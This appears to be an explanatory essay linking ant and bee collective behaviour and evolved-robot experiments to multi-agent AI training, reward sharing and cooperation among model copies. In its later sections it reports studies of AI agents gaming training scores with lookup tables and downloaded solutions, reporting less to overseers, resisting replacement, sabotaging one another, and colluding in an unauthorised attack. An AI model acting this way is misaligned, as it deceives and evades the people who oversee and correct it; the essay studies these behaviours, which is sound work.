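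In 1921 the American naturalist William Beebe described a mill in what is now Guyana. It was about 370 metres around, and an ant took two and a half hours to complete a lap. The ants circled for two days, and most died. In 1944 Theodore Schneirla reported a much smaller mill in Panama, where ants cut off by heavy rain circled until most were dead.

Positive feedback explains both the mill and the neglected sugar solution. Ants treat a strong trail as worth following, although its strength mainly reflects how many ants have used it. In a mill, no ant brings in information from outside the loop, so additional ants strengthen the trail without making it a better guide. Following the trail usually keeps an army ant with her colony, which probably explains why selection has not removed the behaviour despite occasional deaths.

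A honeybee swarm is better protected from this kind of error because scouts inspect a site before they dance for it. If one bee overrates a poor site, the bees she recruits will probably rate it lower and dance less. The site then loses support even if it was popular at first.

### Should AI systems copy house-hunting ants?

An O'Reilly article suggests that the carpenter ant *Camponotus sanctus* could help solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. When a colony moves, its ants assess possible nests separately and choose one without a leader. According to the article, individual ants may choose wrongly 43% of the time, while the colony is up to 95% accurate. The article proposes that developers rely less on perfecting individual AI systems and more on combining many imperfect ones.

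Simple voting could produce an improvement of that size. If each ant choosing between two nests were right 57% of the time, a majority vote of about 135 ants would be right 95% of the time. But this requires the ants' errors to be independent and each ant to be right more often than wrong. If each were right only 43% of the time, the majority would choose the worse nest 95% of the time.

Ant colonies don't always choose better than single ants. Takao Sasaki, Stephen Pratt and colleagues (2013) gave *Temnothorax* ants a choice between two nests and varied how much the nests differed. Colonies chose better than lone ants when the difference was small, but lone ants did better when it was large. In the researchers' model, this happens because positive feedback helps a colony detect a slight difference but can also commit it to an early mistake that a single ant would have avoided.

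The ants' willingness to compromise is also weak evidence for the proposal, because it keeps the colony together but does not make the chosen nest better. O'Reilly's article describes "majority concession", in which the majority sometimes gives up its preferred nest to avoid a split.

A more basic difficulty is that the ants all benefit from a safe nest and disagree mostly about which nest is safest, so their choice does not test whether they have the right goal. Pooling judgements can correct factual errors, but not a wrong goal that all the members share. The article acknowledges that the ants' collective intelligence evolved for survival, not ethics.

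*Independence and interdependence* draws a narrower lesson from honeybees for human institutions such as courts and legislatures. It identifies a class of decisions in which members should influence each other when choosing which options to consider, but judge those options independently. A team of AI agents could do this by sharing a list of proposed solutions and having each agent test them before it sees the others' verdicts. That would prevent one agent's early opinion from spreading through the team, but errors with a common cause would still be correlated.

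### Correlated errors among language models

Copies of one language model can give different answers because they generate text with some randomness. Combining many answers can remove errors caused by that randomness, but not an error that the model makes almost every time.

Suppose a model answers 57% of yes-or-no questions correctly, as in the ant example, but 20% of the questions exploit a weakness that makes every copy answer wrongly. Each copy is then right on about 71% of the remaining questions, so a vote of 135 copies with otherwise independent errors would almost always get those right. The group's overall accuracy would rise to about 80%, and adding more copies would not raise it further. A near-unanimous vote would also be misleading, because the copies would agree most strongly on the questions they all got wrong.

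Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models came from the same company or had the same architecture, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

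Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead models that have little in common, but the effect on a vote is the same. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable, and that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. Both studies tested models that are now well behind the best ones, but neither gives a reason to expect that better models will make more independent errors.

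Each honeybee scout has the advantage of visiting the nest site herself. Ten copies of an AI model that all read the same summary have only one observation between them. AI agents come closer to the scouts' position when they gather different evidence, for example if one runs a program, another reads its code and a third checks the results against outside data. Their conclusions then depend partly on separate observations, even if the agents share a model and some of its weaknesses.

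## Robots evolved to cooperate: testing relatedness and group selection in machines

Biologists can rarely test Hamilton's rule with exact numbers because they can seldom measure how much an insect gives up by helping or how much its nestmates gain. Researchers can set both quantities in a population of simulated robots. They can also choose how similar group members are and whether to select individuals or whole groups. Developers face versions of these last two choices when they train a team of AI agents.

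### Robots that could keep or share their food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, put eight simulated robots in an arena with eight food items. A robot earned a reward by pushing an item to a white wall. If it kept the reward, it received *c* points. If it shared, it received nothing and its seven groupmates divided *b* points equally.

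A small neural network turned readings from each robot's six sensors into wheel speeds and a choice to keep or share. The network's 33 connection strengths served as the robot's genes and started at random values. Robots with more points were more likely to pass on their genes, which occasionally mutated. Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations.

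They varied relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones:

| Genetic types in a group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight clones | 1 |
| Seven clones and one other robot | 0.75 |
| Six clones and two different robots | 0.54 |
| Three clones of one type, three of another, two of a third | 0.25 |
| Eight robots drawn at random | 0 |

In the second row, for example, each of the seven clones has six identical partners out of seven, and the eighth robot has no identical partners. The average is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75.

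By Hamilton's rule, sharing should spread when *r* is greater than *c*/*b*. For example, if *c*/*b* is 0.5, robots should evolve to share at a relatedness of 0.75 but not at 0.25.

For every ratio tested, the switch to sharing occurred where the rule predicted. With a *c*/*b* of 0.01, robots shared nearly all their food in every population with related groupmates and almost none in populations without them. In four combinations *r* equalled *c*/*b*, so robots had nothing to gain or lose by sharing. In these cases, the average level of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, while separate populations drifted in different directions.

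Part of this agreement was built into the experiment. The points simply added up and robots could not choose whom to help, so any other result was unlikely under the theory. But the effects of genes were less simple. Over 40% of the medium-sized single mutations that the researchers introduced changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and genes often altered each other's effects. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson had objected a year earlier that inclusive fitness theory works only if selection is weak and effects add up. The experiment is good evidence that the theory does not require weak selection, but it did not test whether the theory requires effects to add up.

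A separate experiment gave a similar result for the two extremes of relatedness. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports ten simulations in which each robot worked with a clone of itself and ten in which it worked with a random partner. After 500 generations, clones helped each other often. Unrelated robots helped each other less often than they would have by chance, so they were actively avoiding cooperation.

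### Identical or mixed teams, individual or team selection

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, had already varied the level of selection. They evolved 100 teams of ten simulated robots for 300 generations. Some populations had teams of identical robots and others had mixed teams. For both kinds of team, they chose the next generation's parents by either individual or team scores.

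The robots collected small tokens, which one robot could push, and large tokens, which took at least two. The researchers ran each of the four arrangements 20 times on three tasks:

| Task | Who received the points | Which teams did best |
|---|---|---|
| Six small tokens | One point to the robot that delivered the token | Mixed teams with individual selection |
| Four large tokens | One point to every team member | Identical teams, with either kind of selection |
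| Six small and four large tokens | As above for each size | Identical teams, with either kind of selection |

Mixed teams did best on the first task because they tried out ten times as many genomes. When the researchers equalised the number of genomes and tests, this advantage disappeared. On the second task, the best identical teams scored up to 70% higher than mixed ones. A robot in an identical team has to coordinate with only one kind of partner, while a robot in a mixed team has nine different partners that change every generation.

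In the third task, helping the team put a robot at a disadvantage. A large token earned the team ten points, but each robot that helped push it received only one, the same as for a small token it could push alone. Mixed teams under individual selection therefore collected mostly small tokens. This conflict could not affect teams of identical robots, because all members carried the same genome and selecting individuals gave the same result as selecting teams.

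Selecting mixed teams as wholes removed the incentive to favour small tokens, and these robots collected mostly large ones. But they improved slowly, and their final scores were no better than those of mixed teams under individual selection. A team's score contains little information about any one member. If ten members contribute independently and vary equally, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the total. Team selection therefore discarded good genomes in poor teams and kept poor genomes in good ones.

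Waibel and colleagues also changed the scoring partway through a run of mixed teams under individual selection. For 300 generations, the two robots that delivered a large token received five points each, and the robots learned to collect mostly large tokens. When the researchers then divided the same ten points equally among all ten team members, cooperation quickly collapsed. By generation 500, the robots were collecting a larger proportion of the small tokens than of the large ones, and total team performance had fallen.

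Rewarding every member for the team's success was therefore not enough to maintain cooperation when robots were selected individually. The experiments used only tasks that did not benefit from specialisation, so they do not show that teams of identical robots are best in general.

### Individual and shared reward

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts one model according to its scores instead of choosing which genomes to copy, but developers still have to decide whether to score each agent by its own result (individual reward) or by the group's result (shared reward).

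Suppose two coding agents each have a component to finish, worth four points. Either agent can take time to review the other's component. Reviewing costs the reviewer two points on its own work and adds five to its partner's:

| | Own points if the partner reviews | Own points if the partner does not | Team total if the partner reviews | Team total if the partner does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews | 7 | 2 | 14 | 11 |
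| Agent does not review | 9 | 4 | 11 | 8 |

Under individual reward, an agent earns two more points by not reviewing, whatever its partner does, so both agents get four points when they could have had seven. Under shared reward, reviewing raises an agent's reward by three points whatever its partner does.

Developers can also choose a reward between individual and shared. If an agent's reward is its own points plus a fraction *w* of its partner's, reviewing increases that reward when 5*w* is greater than 2, which means *w* must be above 0.4. This is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness. Shared reward sets *w* to 1, so two agents have identical interests, as clones do, even if they run on different models.

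Running both agents on the same model would not have this effect by itself. In the robot experiments, a genome spread according to the points of all its copies, whereas reinforcement learning makes an action more or less likely according to the reward assigned to that action. If developers reward each agent's actions only with that agent's own points, the two points an agent loses by reviewing count against reviewing, and the five points its partner gains are credited to whatever the partner was doing. Training would then make reviewing rarer.

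### When agents learn to do little

When only one of the two coding agents reviews, training reinforces both agents' choices equally, because a shared reward does not separate good contributions from bad ones. Working out how much each agent contributed is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) notes that in teams of language models, developers have to divide credit between agents as well as between the steps of a long task.

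Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents, one that planned and monitored the work and one that did the reasoning. Both ran on the same model and received a reward only for the final answer. The researchers measured an agent's influence by hiding its message and checking how much the next step changed. As training continued, the reasoning agent's influence fell towards zero, and the agent often returned a blank message or repeated what the planner had written.

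With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained pair averaged 52.0% on seven mathematics benchmarks, worse than the 55.1% for one agent trained alone. Shared reward was only part of the cause. The training method also divided the learning signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation earn the same reward, each turn in the shorter one counts twice as much, so the model learns to keep conversations short, and an agent that contributes nothing helps keep them short.

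Removing this division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Zhang and colleagues also rewarded steps that influenced later ones and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when starting again would help. With all three changes, the pair's average rose to 58.4%. But influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a persuasive mistake can also strongly influence later steps. The reward for a correct final answer has to counteract this.

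### Ways to divide the credit

One alternative is the difference reward, which is the team's score minus the score it would have had without one agent's action. Another is the Shapley value, which is the average amount an agent adds to the team's score when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the team could assemble.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares individual, shared and Shapley credit on a run in which two agents report the same finding and a third makes only wrong claims. Here is a simplified version with invented points. The finding is worth 10, the third agent makes one wrong claim that costs 2, and the team's score is therefore 8:

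| Credit rule | First agent | Second agent | Agent with the wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | 10 | 10 | −2 |
| Shared reward | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | −2 |

Individual reward counts the same finding twice, and shared reward gives credit to the agent that only made a mistake. The difference reward gives nothing to the two agents that made the finding, because the team would still have it if either one were removed. The Shapley value splits the credit between them, and the agents' rewards add up to the team's score. But calculating it exactly requires the result for every subset of the team, which means eight subsets for three agents and 512 for nine.

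Difference rewards can work well when researchers can replay a situation exactly. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight simulated firefighting agents. After each step, the simulator reran the step without one agent's action, keeping the random events the same, to measure how much burning that action had prevented. The burn score, which measures how much of the map burned and for how long, was 26.6% with a shared reward and 20.9% with difference rewards. In all eight paired runs, difference rewards also outperformed an individual reward for treating cells next to the fire.

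Developers often cannot replay the situation, so they train a second network, called a critic, to estimate what would have happened. Moghaddasi found that this did no better than shared reward. The critics predicted the team's total result accurately but overestimated the effects of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Chance events affected the fire much more than any one agent's action did, so a critic could predict the total well and still badly misjudge each agent's share. Replaying text is possible but slow, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* notes that such comparisons require a lot of computation when agents write at length.

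### Internal rewards that evolved for the group

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) changed what each agent finds rewarding instead of dividing the group's score. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* tests this approach in two simple five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the players pick too many at once.

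Each agent had one network that chose its actions and a smaller one that gave it an extra, internal reward based on how well all the players had been doing. All five players in a game used the same reward network. The researchers selected action networks by individual score and reward networks by the group's total score.

Agents with no internal reward scored a total of about zero in Cleanup. Evolving a separate reward network for each agent did not help there, because the networks evolved to reward selfish behavior. Agents that shared a reward network solved both games about as well as agents with a hand-designed preference for fairness. Separate networks did work when the researchers grouped cooperative agents together. Like relatedness, this grouping means that helpers mostly help other helpers.

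In Cleanup, the shared networks evolved to treat other players' rewards as rewarding, much like a positive *w* in the example of the two coding agents. As in an ant colony, selection between groups had shaped what each individual responded to. However, Wang and colleagues gave the agents perfect information about each other's rewards, an advantage that ants and most software agents lack.

### Shared reward for language-model teams in 2026

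Developers now use several of these approaches. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moonshot trained only the coordinating agent of Kimi K2.5 and left its sub-agents unchanged, because it was unclear which agent deserved credit for a result and training was unstable. DeepSeek added a collaboration bonus to the team's reward when it trained V4.1-Flash.

Zarov and colleagues used plain shared reward to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a "CEO" that hires up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. The agents communicate through a message board and shared files. Every word any agent writes receives the same learning signal, based on the organisation's total reward. The researchers compare the model's weights to a gene pool because training reinforces whatever roles and actions occur in successful organisations.

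This worked without any estimate of individual contributions. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Agents reviewed each other's work in 67% of attempts, up from 40%. On a set of difficult mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists and 23.8% alone.

Much of the benefit of teamwork came from more computation. When a single agent could write as much as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the gain, although it took about three times as long. The researchers also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed, so the size of the teams is not evidence that shared reward favours large teams. The method needed large batches of attempts to average out the noise in the learning signal, and Zarov and colleagues are unsure whether it would work for hundreds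 of agents.

### When the score is wrong

Shared reward gives agents a common interest in the group's score, whether or not the score measures what the developers want. In one of the Avalon training tasks, organisations had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. One agent ran an existing compiler on the practice programs and built a lookup table from the results. The table scored 1,247, while the best genuine attempt scored 289.

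To guard against such tables, the task renamed variables and changed the spacing in the test programs, but the agent's table ignored those details. After fixing one weakness, organisations often found another. In a set of software repair tasks, the researchers removed the correct solutions from the project history. Agents then downloaded the solutions from the internet in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored an average of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. By the end of training, the team had made 305 fixes to its training tasks.

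When an organisation gets a high score this way, shared reward reinforces everything its agents did during the attempt, including a reviewer's approval. Better credit assignment would not solve this, because training would then reinforce the exploit more precisely. If the team would have scored 289 without the agent that built the table, a difference reward would credit that agent with the extra 958 points.

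A score can also leave out something the developers want. Zarov and colleagues tested the model at different stages of training in scenarios where agents could report a problem to humans. In one, the agents could take control from a human committee, but never did. Early in training they reported a concern to an independent inspector in every run, but from step 100 onwards they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In a scenario about joining a cyberattack, reports fell from 77% of runs to none, although the agents still refused to take part. In a third, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered.

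The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the organisation, but their experiments did not isolate the cause. They plan to reward outside reporting in future training, which would help test that explanation.

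## Many copies of one mind: Shulman's superorganisms and today's model instances

The specialists in Zarov and colleagues' organisations all ran on one model. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, asked in 2010 what would happen if much of an economy consisted of copies of the same mind. He was writing about software emulations of human brains, but parts of his argument also apply to language models.

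### Shulman's argument

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. Shulman calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for insect colonies.

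Shulman's argument starts with productivity, because people work much better when rested and interested than when tired or bored. A firm could save an emulation's state at its best moment, run a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For a longer job, the firm could save a new state once the emulation had learned the background, then run copies of that state on the separate parts. An emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape this arrangement, while a member of a superorganism would accept it.

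Because copies can be deleted freely, a group could also teach thousands of them in different ways, or alter their software, and use the best performers as the template for the next generation. Some improvements would work only in the particular mind the group copies, so rivals could not simply adopt them.

Copies of one saved state also begin with the same motives. The group could test those motives thoroughly once, by staging situations and inspecting the software, and rely on the result for every copy. Experience might change a copy's values, so the group would replace each copy with a fresh one before it had changed much.

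Shulman did not think emulations would need unusual values to accept this. In a survey of philosophers, over a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Some people would die for a cause, and might do so more readily if copies of them could carry on their work. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about each other. A queen ant similarly benefits when her daughters cooperate, even when many are only half-sisters.

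Market competition would then spread the trait. Firms would keep copying emulations until wages fell to the cost of running one. If the hardware for one emulation rents for $10 an hour, an ordinary emulation would earn $10 an hour. A superorganism that gets 20% more work out of the same hardware could pay up to $12. Once it bid the rent above $10, ordinary emulations would no longer earn enough to cover it. A country could ban such groups, but it might then fall behind countries that allowed them.

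Shulman draws two consequences, the first of which is that coordination would become easier. Rival powers could send out joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side, and reset them regularly so that no inspector could take secrets home. These teams could enforce a ban on dangerous weapons and stop a race in which each group makes risky changes to its emulations' minds for a small gain in output.

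The second consequence is a greater risk that one group overrides human values. Billions of copies of one tested state could maintain a permanent dictatorship by staffing its army, bureaucracy and police force with identical loyalties. A superorganism might also start wars that others would avoid. If a surprise attack would destroy the enemy but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers, people who value their own lives would hold back. A superorganism could treat the loss as routine deletion and replace its members afterwards. Unity would make the copies more powerful without improving their aims, just as a united bee colony can still swarm against its keeper's wishes. Shulman therefore recommends selecting and testing the first emulations very carefully.

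### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that Shulman had shown, at most, that groups with shared values would become somewhat larger than they are now. In nature and in human organisations, members of small groups share values much more fully than members of large ones. The parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, which can change their values, and finding and correcting the differences takes a lot of resources.

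Shulman's remedy is to reset the copies, but resetting also erases what they have learned. Hanson points out that there may be no easy way to merge copies that have adapted to different jobs. A single template would have to perform well on average across all jobs, and would probably be worse at each one than a specialist. A superorganism would therefore have to give up either some uniformity or some innovation.

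This objection is strong for emulations but weaker for language models. A developer can train one set of weights on the work of many instances, as Zarov and colleagues did, and instances can leave notes for later ones. Both methods preserve what instances learn but bring back the problem of drift. Training can change a model's values along with its skills, and a misleading note remains after the instance that wrote it has ended.

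Hanson also argues that agents can share values perfectly and still coordinate badly. Experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) support this. Anthropic asked groups of agents on the same model to build a computer game together. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In later runs with two older models, the share of proposed changes accepted into the game fell steeply as groups grew from 10 to 80 agents. Two newer models got most of their changes accepted, but mainly by avoiding each other's files. Only the newest, Sonnet 5, combined a high acceptance rate with real collaboration on shared files. All these models had the same assignment, so the improvement must have come from something other than a better-shared goal.

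Hanson's last main objection is that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. But it may still want to live when that time comes, so somebody has to enforce the contract. Hanson replies that separate groups of emulations would need property rights against each other anyway, and that extending those rights to members of one group would cost little. His reply is persuasive where a legal system works, but it does not cover the cases in which Shulman thought superorganisms would have the greatest advantage, such as relations between hostile states.

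In a later addition to the post, Hanson accepts that all the workers in some range of jobs might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would coordinate a little better as a result. AI developers already train one model intensively and use copies of it for a range of jobs.

### How much carries over to language models

Developers already get most of the productivity that Shulman expected from deletion, because they start every instance from the same saved weights and usually end it when its task is finished, without needing its consent. Competition also favours cooperation among instances, but through developers' choices rather than wages and rent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would move from coordinating agents through prompts to training them as teams.

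Testing a saved state once is less reassuring for language models than Shulman hoped it would be for emulations, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on its recent input. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) that when one instance behaves badly in a particular situation, others in that situation are likely to do the same. Tests in other situations would not reveal the problem, even though every copy would have it.

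It is also unclear what would count as survival for a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers several candidates for the mind in such a system, including the whole model, a single conversation, and the persona the model adopts. Deleting an instance would end the mind on some of these views but not on others.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether a model's view of itself affects its choices. They trained five open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 1,200 short dialogues for each of several identities. The dialogues stated what "I" referred to and when it would cease to exist, but expressed no preferences. The researchers then described a plan to shut down the model and hand its work to a substitute:

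| What the model had learned to identify with | Said an identical copy was itself | Accepted replacement by an identical copy | Accepted replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (no added training) | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| One running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

The results support Shulman's premise that an agent's view of its identity affects whether it accepts deletion. But the same training made models more protective of whatever they identified with. After training, models that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights with different ones. A group of such copies might readily give up any one member but still resist correction of the whole group, which is worse for a developer who needs to fix a fault in their values.

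Hao and Ho also asked models how they would set up a more capable successor. Models without the added training chose to make it follow its human operator in 96% of answers. Models that identified with their goal chose this in 46% of answers, and in 44% they chose to make the successor a continuation of themselves. The questions were hypothetical and multiple-choice, so the answers do not show what a model would do if it controlled a successor.

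### Same weights, same goal, same interest

Shulman's copies share a mind, an aim and a willingness to put the group first. AI agents can share one of these without the others. Two agents have the same weights if they run on the same model, and the same goal if the same outcome would satisfy both. Their interests coincide if anything that raises one agent's payoff raises the other's equally. An agent's payoff here is whatever selection or training acts on.

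Anthropic showed that agents with the same weights can come into conflict. It asked three instances of one model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the instances began to sabotage each other's work, and in many runs one of them locked the others out. Instances of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

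Even identical instructions can create a conflict if they refer to "your own score". In a public goods game, players choose how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the organiser increases and divides equally. Suppose two copies of a model have ten points each and the organiser multiplies the pot by 1.6. Every point contributed then returns 0.8 to each player:

| | The other copy contributes 10 | The other copy contributes nothing |
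|---|---|---|
| A copy contributes 10 | 16 | 8 |
| A copy contributes nothing | 18 | 10 |

Each copy earns two more points by contributing nothing, whatever the other does, so both contribute nothing and end up with 10 points each instead of 16. Instructing both to maximise the total score would remove the conflict, as shared reward did for the two coding agents.

Clonal ants would contribute if the points were offspring. Each point contributed leaves the giver 0.2 points worse off and the other player 0.8 better off, so under Hamilton's rule natural selection favours giving when relatedness is above 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so their interests coincide with each other's, though not necessarily with anyone else's. The Cape honeybee clone, for example, parasitises other honeybee colonies. Shared weights do not make the interests of model copies coincide when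 developers reward each copy only for its own points.

A copy might still contribute because it expects its twin to reason as it does. Suppose it assigns probability *b* to the twin matching its choice, and assumes the twin will otherwise contribute nothing. Contributing everything then earns 16*b* + 8(1 − *b*) on average, while contributing nothing earns 10. Contributing is better when *b* is above one quarter, the same threshold as for relatedness. But a clonal ant would gain by helping a twin that could never help her in return, whereas an agent that relies on matching choices has no reason to help once it knows what its twin has done.

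Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory allows an agent to treat its own choice as evidence of what its twin will choose, but causal decision theory does not, because one choice does not cause the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a mathematical theory in which agents use their own plans to predict similar agents, and these predictions can justify cooperation between twins.

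### What models do when they think they are playing against copies

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same conflict as the example above. They told each model how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level because it treated the other player's decision as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and cooperated less at higher scores.

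The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players. Their cooperation therefore seems to rest more on the likelihood that players will choose alike than on loyalty to kin. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. If nine other agents each have an independent 90% chance of matching a choice, the chance that all nine match it is only 39%.

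Some of the models cooperated even when the similarity score came from random coin tosses. A false claim of similarity could therefore win an agent's cooperation, much as a queen-like coating protects a worker's egg. Agents that really are similar may still fail to cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma run by Anthropic, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same moment.

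Experiments that tell models they are playing against themselves give mixed results. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, used the public goods game described above, over 20 rounds. They told models either that the other player was "another AI agent" or that it was the same model. In the first two studies this second statement was false, since GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. The table gives the average change in contributions, out of ten points, when a model believed it was playing against itself:

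| Model | Study 1, both told to put the common good first | Study 1, both told to put their own payoff first | Study 2, common good | Study 2, own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

The second study reworded the instructions, no longer reminded models each round who they were playing, and stopped asking for their reasoning. Most of the effects shrank, and some changed direction. A third study used four real copies of each model. When instructed to put the common good first, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told the other players were copies, but GPT-4o showed no significant change. Telling a model that it is playing a copy affects some models, but the direction of the effect depends on the model and the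 wording. All four models are much less capable than today's best models.

Better reasoning does not reliably make models more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that stronger reasoning led to less cooperation in a public goods game. Copies of the same model could be an exception. Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models looked more favourably on evidential decision theory, which tends to favour cooperation between copies.

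Models may also respond more to a label than to the weights behind it. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups that had to elect a leader or vote members out. No agent gained by favouring its own family, but factions formed in all 24 experiments that displayed family names, even when the researchers had shuffled the names so they no longer matched the models. None formed in the 12 experiments without names. Across the tasks, displaying family names lowered the success rate from 96% to 81%.

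*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a weaker effect on opinions. Models gave in to a mistaken majority 13.3% of the time without group labels and 16.7% of the time when the majority belonged to their own group. When the group was a model family, the increase was not statistically significant.

### Why instances help each other

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, roughly 700 instances of OpenAI's models helped each other attack another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, although OpenAI had not given them that goal. Shared weights alone cannot explain this cooperation, because Anthropic's three instances shared weights and fought, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some instances declined to join the attack.

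One proposed explanation is group identity. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that an instance that sees others call themselves a "swarm" may begin to think of itself as a member, put the group's interests first and spread the term further. The experiments on labels and self-descriptions make this plausible. But instances might also use the term just to describe a group they joined for another reason. The post proposes checking whether such language increased over time and whether the agents that used it deferred more to the group.

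A reader suggested in a comment on the post that instances help others because they expect help with their own tasks in return. Unrelated agents, with no shared weights or identity, could do the same. If so, an instance should stop helping when it has nothing left to gain. The post's author replied that there was some evidence for both explanations and that both could be true.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised collaboration began as a side effect of training agents to work together. Anderson adds that agents trained to take orders from a coordinator may become too willing to accept tasks from other agents. That habit could serve whoever gives the instructions, much as ant workers keep rearing brood after a foreign queen has taken over their nest. Differences between developers also suggest that training matters. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on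 cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found that Anthropic's models cooperated in 69–72% of prisoner's dilemma choices, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. The games did not specifically test cooperation between copies, so they are only indirect evidence.

Developers could separate the explanations by training two versions of a model, one only on solo tasks and the other also on teamwork. They could then let instances help each other when doing so would leave the helper worse off. Hiding which agents run on the same model would remove one basis for a group identity, and keeping agents anonymous and never pairing them twice would remove the chance of a returned favour. If only the version trained on teamwork still helped, its training would be the most likely cause.

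## Teams of language-model agents that share a goal but neglect safety

Agents that run on the same model and share a written goal have little reason to compete. But a team of them can produce something that a single agent on that model would have refused to make or would have fixed. Two overlapping groups of researchers, several of them at Anthropic, showed this in 2026.

### More effective, less ethical

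*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) compares single agents with "AI organizations" on 12 tasks. An AI organization is a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client, and in the other two, a team wrote software. The researchers based each consultancy task on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, so the most profitable advice was likely to harm somebody.

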